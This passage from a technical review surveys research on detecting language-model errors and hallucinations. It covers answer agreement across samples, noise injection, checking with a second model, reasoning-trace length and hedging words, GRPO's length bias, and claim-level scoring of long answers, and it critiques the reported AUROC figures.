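The study doesn't establish why reasoning has this effect. One possibility is that a reasoning trace lets the model correct random slips, such as arithmetic mistakes, but not a misreading of the problem that it makes every time. The remaining errors would then be more alike across samples.

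Evidence from a model without a reasoning mode suggests that the answer is usually settled before the model writes it. Bahuguna looked at samples in which Qwen2.5 7B departed from its majority answer. When the model wrote the answer letter, it typically favoured its choice over the next option by at least 780 million to one. The variation between samples would then come from the working that precedes the answer. If reasoning leads different samples to the same mistake, their final answers will agree.

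### Why agreement still separated right from wrong

One might expect more concentrated errors to ruin agreement as a signal, but its AUROC fell only modestly:

| Model and problems | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| 8B, other four benchmarks | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| 32B, other four benchmarks | 0.893 | 0.830 |

The collision index measures how often wrong answers match each other, while AUROC compares the agreement on right answers with the agreement on wrong ones. Suppose a model's eight samples all agree when it is right, but when it is wrong, five agree and the other three each give a different answer. The collision index is 20/56, or 0.36, and the AUROC of agreement is 1. If seven of the eight wrong samples agree instead, the index rises to 0.75, but the AUROC is still 1. The AUROC drops only when wrong answers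 become as unanimous as right ones.

On open-ended mathematics problems, wrong answers were mostly less unanimous than that. Even with reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem differed about half the time. Wrong answers agreed much more often on multiple-choice questions, where the AUROCs were also lower. On MMLU-Pro, turning reasoning on reduced the 8B model's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.723. On GPQA Diamond, the AUROC hardly changed (0.735 to 0.742), although the paper's text says agreement worked better there without reasoning.

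Lucky guesses also limit AUROC in multiple choice. Suppose a model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. If no signal can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions for which it gave a usable answer. With four options, this means that it answered about 18% of them from knowledge and got 53% of its right answers by chance. The highest AUROC that agreement could reach is then 0.735. The actual AUROC was 0.605, which is poor, but less poor than it looks when compared with 1.

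Entropy over the eight final answers gave similarly strong results for all eight models in the study, which included versions of Olmo 3 and Gemma 3. Its average AUROC across the five benchmarks ranged from 0.828 to 0.879. Althoubi also studied output length, which predicted errors better on open mathematics problems than on multiple-choice questions.

### Adding noise inside the model

If ordinary sampling keeps producing the same wrong answer, changing the model slightly might make the answers vary. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, added small random numbers to the activations in the later layers of a model. They kept the noise fixed within each sample and drew new noise for the next, so each sample in effect came from a slightly different model.

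The argument for adding noise distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. The first is how a single trained model spreads its probability, which ordinary sampling shows. The second arises because many slightly different models would fit the same training data about equally well, and they might answer differently where the data provides little evidence. Adding noise imitates drawing from those models and takes little compute. An answer with strong support in the data should stay the same under small changes, while a guess might not.

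The researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the final answers across ten samples, ignoring the reasoning before them. For Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, noise raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761 and left accuracy almost unchanged. The AUROC rose in all 15 combinations of five models and three question sets. The gains ranged from 2.1 to 6.7 points on GSM8K but were at most 1.8 points on TriviaQA, where one was 0.02.

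These results cover errors in general. Liu and colleagues labelled a question as a hallucination when most of the ten answers were wrong, but didn't separate the questions on which ordinary samples all agreed. So it isn't clear how often noise makes the answers vary when the model would otherwise repeat the same error. A false belief firmly established in training might persist under noise as well as a true one. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which most commercial services don't provide.

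### Consulting a second model

A different model may not make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's internal state, and combined its output with that of a probe on the first model. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.792 to 0.866.

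Larger second models helped more. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B, second models with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to at most 0.845, while Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's internal state, so the method amounted to having a much larger model check the answer.

Two models can also share an error. Ding found 14 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on ten of them, or 71%, compared with an expected 38% given how often each model chose each letter. Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, about 3.5 times the 45 shared errors expected if the models failed independently. (Some of that excess must come from hard questions, which both models are likely to get wrong even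 if they share no misconceptions.)

These findings are compatible with the 9.6% figure. When one model gets a question wrong, a second model often gets it right, and the disagreement exposes the error. When both are wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

### What more samples add

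Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured the value of extra samples for three reasoning models on 17 tasks. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number up to 100. With several samples, they averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer. They then combined agreement and stated confidence into one score by taking their simple average.

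| AUROC | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 5 samples | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

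Two samples can only agree or differ, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. Going from two samples to five breaks some of these ties and adds about 6 points, while the next three samples add only 2 to 3 more. Combining agreement between two samples with the model's stated confidence works better than using either signal alone with eight samples.

Combining the two signals helps most when there are few samples. As the number of samples grows, the signals rank the questions more similarly, and combining them helps less. The exact weighting makes little difference as long as both signals contribute.

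Del and colleagues also compared long and short reasoning in one model, gpt-oss-20b, and found that agreement was a weaker signal with long reasoning when both had the same token budget. Long traces leave room for fewer samples within that budget, which could explain part of the difference. Althoubi's comparison, which used eight samples in both modes, also suggests that agreement is a weaker signal with long reasoning.

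Extra samples help least with errors that a model almost always repeats. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.95, all the samples in a set of ten will repeat it about 60% of the time, and all the samples in a set of 50 will do so about 8% of the time. The set of 50 will usually contain a different answer, but about 95% of its samples will still agree on the wrong one, and many right answers get a similar level of agreement.

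## Length of reasoning traces

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute with reasoning models. In Althoubi's study, Qwen3 8B wrote an average of 5,251 tokens per MATH-500 problem with its reasoning mode on and 1,200 with it off, and ten samples took ten times as many. Measuring the length of a single trace requires no extra sampling. Researchers disagree about how well trace length predicts errors, and about whether reasoning training makes it predictive.

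### Trace length and stated confidence

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six are versions of Qwen2.5 that were trained further, so the researchers could compare them with Qwen2.5 itself. They used ten datasets covering medicine, science and general knowledge. One of these, Folktexts, contains questions about whether a person described in US census data earns more than a certain amount. A language model graded the answers.

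Three prompts also asked for the model's confidence. One wanted a phrase such as "highly likely", another a number from 0 to 100, and the third the model's five best guesses with a confidence for each. These are the average AUROCs over the ten datasets for the prompt that asked for a number:

| Model (32B) | Stated confidence | Trace length | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no reasoning training | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.674 |
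| iw-SFT | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| R1-Distill | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.746 |

(Skywork-OR1 and R1-Distill started from a version of Qwen2.5 without instruction tuning, so the first row isn't exactly their starting point.)

Devic's group combined the two signals by rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adding them. For the 32B reasoning models, the sum did better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Most of the exceptions came from Folktexts and NonambigQA (a set of short factual questions), where stated confidence alone did better.

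Part of the benefit probably comes from breaking ties. Skywork-OR1 could have stated its confidence as any whole number but gave only multiples of five, most often 85 and 95. Hundreds of answers therefore had the same stated confidence, and trace length could be used to rank them.

Trace length works about as well as a signal when the prompt doesn't ask about confidence. In the three 32B models tested with a prompt that asked only for an answer, its average AUROC changed by at most 0.005. But length was a poor signal on SuperGPQA, the hardest dataset, where the reasoning models got fewer than half the questions right. With the number prompt, its AUROC on that dataset was between 0.57 and 0.60.

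### Forking tokens and hedging words

Devic and colleagues attribute much of the signal to "forking tokens", which a model tends to write at points where its next-token distribution has high entropy, so the text could easily have gone another way. Typical examples are "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait". For each model and dataset, the researchers took the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy among those that appeared in at least 20 responses, and counted them in each trace.

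For OpenThinker2, this count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length in the same runs. For Qwen2.5 without reasoning training, neither measure worked well (0.586 and 0.595). A single word did nearly as well as all 50, but the researchers chose the best word using the same answers they scored it on, which inflates its score. "Maybe" was the best word on seven of the ten datasets.

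They suggest that reinforcement learning raises the entropy at these forks because higher entropy helps a model explore, and that the number of forks then reflects the model's uncertainty. But counts of almost any common word rise with length, which weakens the evidence for this. A trace that is twice as long will contain about twice as many "maybes" even if the model is no less sure. The median correlation between the number of forks and length was above 0.8, and adding length to the fork count raised the AUROC by only 0.001. The two measures carry nearly the same information, so these results can't show whether forks make traces longer or long traces just contain more forks.

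A second test used a fixed list of six hedging words, and their total count predicted errors about as well as length did. But one of the six is "or", which appears in any long text, and the search pattern printed in the paper also matches words that end in "or", such as "for". The count is therefore partly a measure of length.

Althoubi concludes that hedge counts are really a measure of length. For Qwen3 8B on MATH-500, with reasoning on, the number of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.807. This fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, when Althoubi regressed out length using ranks rather than raw values. Dividing the count by length instead lowered the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.611. The paper doesn't explain why the two starting values differ.

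For this model and benchmark, counting hedges adds nothing to counting tokens. This doesn't refute the forking-token explanation, because if uncertainty leads to forks and forks lead to more text, controlling for length also removes the effect of the forks.

The method can also produce odd values. For Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC of the hedge count fell from 0.467 to 0.148, more likely because this model rarely hedges than because hedging, for a given length, is a strong sign of a right answer. If most outputs contain no hedges, those outputs all have a count of zero, and subtracting a sloping line from a constant leaves length with its sign reversed. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so reversed length would score 0.107.

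Other evidence suggests that hedging carries some information beyond length. *U-Space* counted how many different words from a published list of uncertainty terms appeared in each trace. This count had AUROCs of 0.559 for Gemma 4, 0.604 for Qwen3.5 and 0.634 for Magistral 1.1, all lower than those for trace length. Among traces of similar length, the AUROCs fell to 0.521, 0.544 and 0.586, so some of the signal remained for Magistral.

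Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, compare hedging with checking. Their hedge-to-verify ratio is

HVR = h / (v + 1),

where h is the number of hedges in the trace, such as "maybe" or "not sure", and v is the number of phrases that signal a check, such as "let me check". A short trace with four hedges and one check scores 2. A trace five times as long, with 20 hedges and 19 checks, scores only 1, so the longer trace looks more certain. They tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, and the ratio had a higher AUROC than trace length in 15 of the 21 combinations. That would be hard to explain if hedges were only a proxy for length.

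They also found that 96.1% of the 1,384 traces without any hedges led to right answers, compared with about 80% of all traces. Short traces are less likely to contain a hedge, so some of this difference may still come from length. The researchers rechecked the 54 answers graded wrong and judged only eight to be real errors, which would raise the figure to 99.4%. But they didn't recheck the 1,330 answers graded right, so rechecking could only raise the figure.

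### Question difficulty

Devic and colleagues tested whether trace length predicts errors only because harder problems produce longer traces, as is probably the case for solution length on GSM8K. They used 10,000 problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset in which a language model has rated the difficulty of each problem. OpenThinker2 solved 86.3% of them. The traces for its right answers grew steadily longer as difficulty rose, but within each difficulty level, length still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

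This rules out difficulty as the whole explanation only if the ratings are good. The levels are broad, and the easiest group combines levels 1 to 4, so each group still mixes easier and harder problems. The researchers also acknowledge that a problem one model rates as easy can be hard for another. A stricter test would hold difficulty constant by sampling the same problem many times and comparing the traces that ended in right answers with those that ended in wrong ones.

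### The length bias in GRPO

The third possible cause is the training algorithm. Many developers train reasoning models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and each answer gets an advantage A, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. Leaving out some details, answer i contributes

(1/Lᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢ rᵢₜ

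to the quantity that training maximises. Lᵢ is the length of the answer, and rᵢₜ is the probability of its t-th token under the current model divided by the probability when the model wrote it.

The factor 1/Lᵢ creates the bias. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 200 tokens and the other 2,000. Each token gets a weight of −0.005 in the short answer and −0.0005 in the long one, so training discourages the long answer's tokens only a tenth as strongly. If both answers were right and had equal positive advantages, the short answer's tokens would be encouraged ten times as strongly. Training therefore favours shorter answers among the right ones and longer answers among the wrong ones, which makes length a signal of error.

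A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this factor. Devic's group trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems with each of the two algorithms. The average AUROC of length over the ten datasets rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the signal can strengthen even without the biased factor.

However, both increases are small compared with the differences in the first table, where the 32B reasoning models score 0.09 to 0.14 higher than Qwen2.5. More than two-thirds of the gain from Dr. GRPO also comes from just two datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the bias contributes to the larger differences.

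Results from the other models don't settle this either. Skywork-OR1's developers used a version of GRPO without the length term, and its wrong answers were still much longer than its right ones. But they started from R1-Distill, which was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek had trained R1 with GRPO. The other models in the study were also trained on R1's traces, so all six could have picked up the pattern from R1.

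### Means and medians

On TriviaQA, the lengths of the answers after training give different impressions depending on the average used (lengths are in characters):

| Algorithm | Mean, right | Mean, wrong | Median, right | Median, wrong | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 795 | 2,846 | 631 | 836 | 0.643 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1,003 | 1,314 | 921 | 1,093 | 0.683 |

GRPO's wrong answers are 3.6 times as long as its right ones by mean length and 1.3 times as long by median length. A few extremely long answers can produce this difference. Assuming four characters per token, it would be enough for about 20 of the 341 wrong answers to reach the 8,192-token limit.

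AUROC depends only on the order of the lengths, so Dr. GRPO can have a higher AUROC despite a much smaller gap between the mean lengths. GRPO's bias should produce a tail of very long wrong answers, so the bias may well be real but do little to help length separate right answers from wrong ones.

### When length points the wrong way

Before reasoning training, Qwen2.5 7B tended to give shorter answers on NonambigQA when it was wrong. The AUROC of length as a predictor of errors was 0.434. Training with GRPO raised it to 0.477 and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.516, both still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

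The prompt made a larger difference than this training did. These are the AUROCs of length under the three prompts in the main experiment:

| Model and dataset | Phrase | Number | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, NonambigQA | 0.422 | 0.439 | 0.647 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, NonambigQA | 0.513 | 0.531 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, TriviaQA | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.759 |
| R1-Distill 32B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.726 | 0.723 |

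When the prompt asked for five guesses, length worked better on TriviaQA for Qwen2.5 32B than for R1-Distill. Over all ten datasets, Qwen2.5 32B averaged 0.631 and R1-Distill 0.651 under this prompt, a much smaller gap than under the other two prompts. The prompt allowed fewer guesses when there were fewer possible answers, so the length of the list may have reflected how many candidates the model considered plausible.

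Devic and colleagues' results for this prompt show that the signal can be present in Qwen2.5 without reasoning training, although they write that it is "not present in base models", by which they mean this model.

### Whether reasoning training creates the signal

The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* still states that reasoning training "fundamentally alters the relationship between trace length and accuracy". Althoubi had expected to find the same and recorded in advance a prediction that length would be more closely tied to correctness with reasoning. The prediction failed. These are the AUROCs of output length on the open-ended problems of MATH-500:

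| Model | Writes a reasoning trace | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 0.929 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | yes | 0.897 |
| Gemma 3 12B | no | 0.893 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | yes | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | yes | 0.865 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | yes | 0.857 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | no | 0.854 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | no | 0.838 |

The mean is 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. Traces that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer have little effect on this comparison. They make up about a tenth of the wrong outputs from Qwen3 8B with reasoning on, and excluding them could lower its AUROC to no less than 0.85. (On AIME they make up more than a quarter, so length could look considerably better there than it would without them.)

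Only the two Gemma models can be used to test whether reasoning training is necessary, because Qwen3 has had that training even when its reasoning mode is off. According to Althoubi, Gemma 3 had none. It still works through problems in its answers, which are about 800 tokens each on MATH-500, so their length can vary considerably. Comparing each Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off shows the effect of writing a trace. The AUROC was slightly higher with reasoning on, by 0.030 for the 8B model and 0.011 for the 32B.

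Althoubi attributes the conflict with Devic's group to the format of the answers. Length had AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. On this view, the length of the working for competition problems varies greatly with their difficulty, while responses to the knowledge and multiple-choice questions that Devic's group mostly used vary too little in length for it to be as informative.

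This fits the broad pattern, but the difference could come from subject matter rather than question format, because every open-ended benchmark in Althoubi's study is competition mathematics and both multiple-choice benchmarks are mostly about other subjects. Althoubi also states that the multiple-choice range covers everything Devic's group found, which is wrong for individual datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the AUROC of length for iw-SFT was as high as 0.829.

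Althoubi's other results are consistent with reasoning having some effect. Length performed worse on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500 in all eight models. Subtracting the reported drops from the values above gives 0.736 to 0.778 for the four models with reasoning and 0.709 to 0.727 for the four without. The groups don't overlap, but their means differ by only about 0.03, and the figures combine benchmarks of very different difficulty.

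Althoubi has shown that length can predict a model's errors on open mathematics even without reasoning training. Devic and colleagues have shown that length became a better signal in one family of models after training on R1's traces, at least when the prompt didn't ask for several guesses. Both findings can hold if the training mainly matters where a model would otherwise answer briefly whether or not it knew the answer.

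### Trace length in newer models

The October 2026 results in *U-Space* extend the evidence beyond Qwen2.5. Averaged over four benchmarks, trace length had an AUROC of 0.701 for Gemma 4, 0.677 for Qwen3.5 and 0.678 for Magistral 1.1. The models wrote these traces normally, whereas the padding experiment lengthened traces artificially. The averages combine olympiad mathematics with multiple-choice and trivia questions, so they don't show whether format matters.

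The median length of wrong traces was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of right ones, depending on the benchmark. But the lengths overlapped heavily, so a single long trace is weak evidence of an error. The ratios also pool the three models, so differences in the models' usual lengths could distort them.

Pandey and colleagues call trace length inconsistent across models. Its mean AUROC was 0.696, but individual results ranged from 0.524 to 0.827:

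| Model | BBH | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.568 | 0.767 | 0.685 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.623 | 0.761 | 0.696 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.649 | 0.777 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.524 | 0.736 | 0.631 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.772 | 0.793 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.723 | 0.809 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.827 | 0.635 | 0.612 |

Some of this spread is noise, since each result comes from at most 300 questions. If a model gets 30 of them wrong, the standard error is about 0.06, which is too small to explain the whole range.

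The inconsistency comes as much from the questions as from the models. On GPQA Diamond, six of the seven models have values between 0.736 and 0.809. BBH has the widest range, and its value is the lowest or second-lowest for every model except Gemini. BBH is a collection of very different reasoning tasks. Some may need long traces even when they are easy, which would weaken the link between length and error.

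For Claude, Grok and Gemini, the researchers could measure only the length of the summary that the provider shows instead of the full trace. Summarising doesn't seem to remove the signal, because the mean AUROC was 0.726 for these three models and 0.674 for the four with full traces. The comparison is rough, since the models differ in other ways.

The study also tested the sum of trace length and stated confidence. The sum's mean AUROC was 0.775, compared with 0.745 for confidence alone, so adding length helped on average. But the sum beat both of its parts in only 11 of 21 cases, whereas Devic's group found that it did so in 110 of 120 with models built from Qwen2.5. Six of the 11 cases were on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark where length itself worked best. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BBH, adding length lowered the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.714.

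## Long answers, summaries and image descriptions

A biography or summary makes dozens of claims, whereas a short factual answer makes one and a reasoning trace leads to one. Some of those dozens are true and some false, so a single grade of right or wrong describes the text poorly. A longer biography or summary is also more likely to contain an error, even if the model is just as sure of each claim.

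### More claims, more chances of error

Suppose each claim in a text is false with probability q, and errors occur independently. All n claims are then true with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a text with two claims contains an error about 10% of the time, and a text with 20 claims about 64% of the time. In a collection with equal numbers of both, length would predict which texts contain errors, with an AUROC of 0.79, even though every claim is equally reliable.

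Real errors aren't quite independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts and almost none between facts further apart. That would lower the 64% only to about 60%. Differences in accuracy between subjects have a larger effect. If the model makes no errors on half of its subjects and gets 10% of claims wrong on the rest, the average error rate is still 5%, but only 44% of the 20-claim texts contain an error.

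A study of long texts can measure whether a text contains any error, what share of its claims are false, or whether later claims are false more often than earlier ones. In the first example, longer texts are much more likely to contain an error, even though 5% of claims are false at every length and the last claim is as reliable as the first.

### Grading the whole text

Agnimo and colleagues tested response length as a sign of hallucination on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers based on supplied passages, and texts written from structured data. Human annotators had marked every stretch of text that the source contradicted or didn't support, and any response with a marked stretch counted as a hallucination. For Llama 2 13B, the hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest. Length had an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, 0.70 for Mistral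 7B and 0.60 for Llama 2 7B. Within each fifth, its AUROC was close to chance (0.54 to 0.57 on average), as expected when the responses being compared have similar lengths.

A constant error rate per claim would produce the whole rise if the longest responses made about six times as many claims as the shortest. Differences between the three tasks could also contribute. So the rise doesn't show that longer responses were less accurate per claim.

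Most responses counted as hallucinations were largely faithful to the source. Of Llama 2 13B's 1,110 such responses, more than half had less than 10% of their tokens marked as hallucinated, and only 90 had at least 25% marked.

The same study includes LongWiki, a set of questions that call for long encyclopedia-style answers. A language model splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Length had an average AUROC of 0.49 on LongWiki. This is weak evidence against length, because 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's valid answers ran to the 256-token limit and so hardly differed in length. The grading rule also penalises short answers. It combines the share of supported claims with their number, up to a quota of 32, so an answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.476 and counts as an error. Counting any answer with a false claim as an error would be no better, since Llama 2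 13B's answers averaged 19 claims with only 42% supported, so nearly all of them would fail.

### Chest X-rays

*HalluCXR* tested six models on 856 chest X-rays, with three requests for each image: describe all the findings, say whether one specific finding is present, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that might explain the image). Hallucinated responses averaged 1,297 characters and the others 402. The AUROC of 0.782 mentioned earlier combines all three requests. The lengths and hallucination rates below are averages over the six models.

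| Request | Mean length in characters | Hallucination rate | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular finding | 263 | 33% | 0.449 |
| All findings | 1,284 | 87% | 0.645 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1,585 | 95% | 0.789 |

The overall figure mostly reflects differences between the requests. A score based only on the type of request, ranked in the order of the table, would have an AUROC of 0.84, higher than that of length.

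The AUROC of 0.789 for differential diagnosis has a similar problem. About two-thirds of the responses without hallucinations came from BiomedCLIP, which averaged 128 characters, while every other model averaged at least 1,399. Just separating BiomedCLIP from the rest would give an AUROC of about 0.77. The results for individual models, which range from 0.712 to 0.908, avoid this problem but combine all three requests. None of these figures therefore shows how well length indicates hallucination for one model doing one task.

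A differential diagnosis is supposed to name conditions the patient may not have, but the automatic grader counts a finding as fabricated if the response affirms it and the reference labels don't include it. The grader also counts omissions, which made up 30% of the errors in the study. A longer description should leave out fewer findings, so counting omissions probably weakens the link between length and error.

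When a question is about one finding, only one claim in the response matters, so a longer response has few extra chances to be wrong. Differences between models may have pushed the AUROC below 0.5. Qwen2-VL was wrong most often (65% of the time), and its answers averaged 207 characters, while LLaVA-NeXT wrote the longest answers (396 characters) and was wrong only 21% of the time.

### The share of claims that are false

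Zhao's group measured accuracy claim by claim. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. At 100 words, 94.5% of the facts had support in Wikipedia or a Google search. That share fell to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the share fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These drops are small, but the figures for longer biographies average the extra facts with those that a short biography would include anyway. If the number of facts is proportional to the number of words, about 10.5% of the facts in the extra 400 words lacked support, nearly twice the 5.5% in the 100-word version.

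Even so, whether a biography contains any error depends far more on the number of claims than on the rise in the error rate. If the short version has 12 claims and the long one 60, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error rises from 49% to 99.7%. It would still rise to 97% if the error rate stayed at 5.5%.

The grader could account for part of the decline in accuracy. It disagreed with human judges on 10.7% of 786 facts, a larger share than the error rate it was measuring. Minor details are also harder to find in Wikipedia or with a single search, so a long biography could score lower even if all its details were true.

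### Why later claims are worse

The researchers tested three explanations for the decline. The first was snowballing. They changed a detail in the opening sentence of each biography, such as a birth date, and had GPT-4o continue the text. The accuracy of the opening sentence dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the accuracy of the next sentence dropped only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Accuracy across all the sentences after the first rose slightly. However, a wrong birth date may be too minor to cause later errors, and a wrong profession might have had more effect.

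The second explanation was that a model becomes less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. GPT-4o wrote about a person's early life and then 200 words about the person's career. When the first part grew from 100 words to about 400, the accuracy of the career section fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The third was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. The researchers compared 400 words on a single part of someone's life with 400 words divided between two parts. Dividing the text raised accuracy on the same topics by 2.3 to 2.9 points. Since the total length was the same, the difference came from how much the model had to write about each topic. This agrees with the earlier experiments on lists, in which models named correct items first and then invented more. But Zhao's group tested only GPT-4o, and only on biographies.

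Experiments with image descriptions show a similar pattern. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied three models' descriptions of 500 photographs. They recorded where each object was mentioned, as a fraction of the description's length. Objects that weren't in the picture tended to be mentioned late, and position alone separated them from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.71 for each model. The entropy of the model's next-token distribution did no better (0.66 to 0.71).

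To test whether length itself caused the model to invent objects, Zheng's group cropped each photograph to about a third of its area in one experiment. In another, they put two sentences describing the photograph in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier, and adding more description to the prompt made them appear earlier still. Both also left the model with fewer real objects to mention, which would explain the result. The experiments don't rule out a separate effect of length, but they show that where a model starts inventing objects depends on how much it has left to describe.

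The pattern is less consistent in summaries. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided summaries of Wikipedia articles into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported each part. In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries, the last part scored 3 to 12 points below the average of the other four at all eight source lengths tested. With Mistral 7B, the last part scored below that average at only two of the eight lengths.

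The scoring method may exaggerate the decline. It compares each fact with passages of the source one at a time and keeps the best match, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several passages can get a low score. Yang's group checked whether summaries naturally score lower towards the end by comparing Llama's summaries of news articles with ones written by people. Scores for the human summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered. This doesn't settle the question, because the human summaries are lists of highlights, which don't usually end with an overview.

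When the researchers had Llama summarise a document in sections and then merge the summaries, the gap between the last part and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0. The gap may have arisen because the model runs short of material it can summarise accurately, but the shorter inputs could also have reduced it.

### Comparing samples claim by claim

Comparing whole samples works poorly when each contains many claims. Two long texts imply each other only if all their claims match, so semantic entropy can place nearly every sample in its own group. In the study by Agnimo and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.54 on LongWiki and 0.42 on RAGTruth. Variation in length is also hard to interpret, because samples can differ in how many true details they include.

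Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared methods that score each claim separately. The simplest has three steps:

1. A language model splits the original answer into claims.
2. The model under test writes several more answers to the same prompt.
3. A language model or a smaller classifier estimates how strongly each new answer supports each claim, and the average is that claim's score.

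Suppose the original answer makes three claims about a town's bandstand, and ten samples treat them as follows:

| Claim | Support | Contradict | Don't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stands in the park | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| It opened in 1893 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| John Smith designed it | 4 | 6 | 0 |

If only supporting samples count, the scores are 1, 0.3 and 0.4, so the opening date looks less certain than the architect even though no sample contradicts the date. Counting every sample that doesn't contradict the claim changes the scores to 1, 1 and 0.4. Only the architect then looks uncertain, but an invented detail that appears in no other sample would also score 1.

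Asking about each claim directly avoids the problem of silence. Farquhar's group introduced a method in which a language model turns the claim into a question, such as "Who designed the bandstand?", and the model under test answers it several times. The answers are short, so the usual measures of content spread apply. *IUQ* (2026) also works this way but allows several questions per claim, because one claim may contain two facts, such as a birth year and a birthplace.

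The extra questions require much more computation. With 20 claims and ten samples, comparing claims with whole answers takes 200 checks but only ten new answers. Asking one question per claim takes 200 new answers, though short ones. Asking five questions per claim, one of the options tested in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), takes 1,000.

Another approach links every claim to the samples that support it and scores the claim by its place in the resulting network. *SeSE* (2025) treats claims with few connections as uncertain. Bouchard and colleagues tested other network scores and question-based methods, and found that a simpler method, directly checking whether whole samples support each claim, worked at least as well. This may mean that a claim's absence from a sample is informative, if models tend to leave out details they are unsure of. Scoring claims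 also generally worked better than scoring sentences, which can combine a true claim with a false one.

If the claim scores were accurate probabilities, their average would give the expected share of true claims. Their product would give the chance that the text contains no errors, assuming the claims are independent. For example, three claims with probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 have an average of 0.77 and a product of 0.36.

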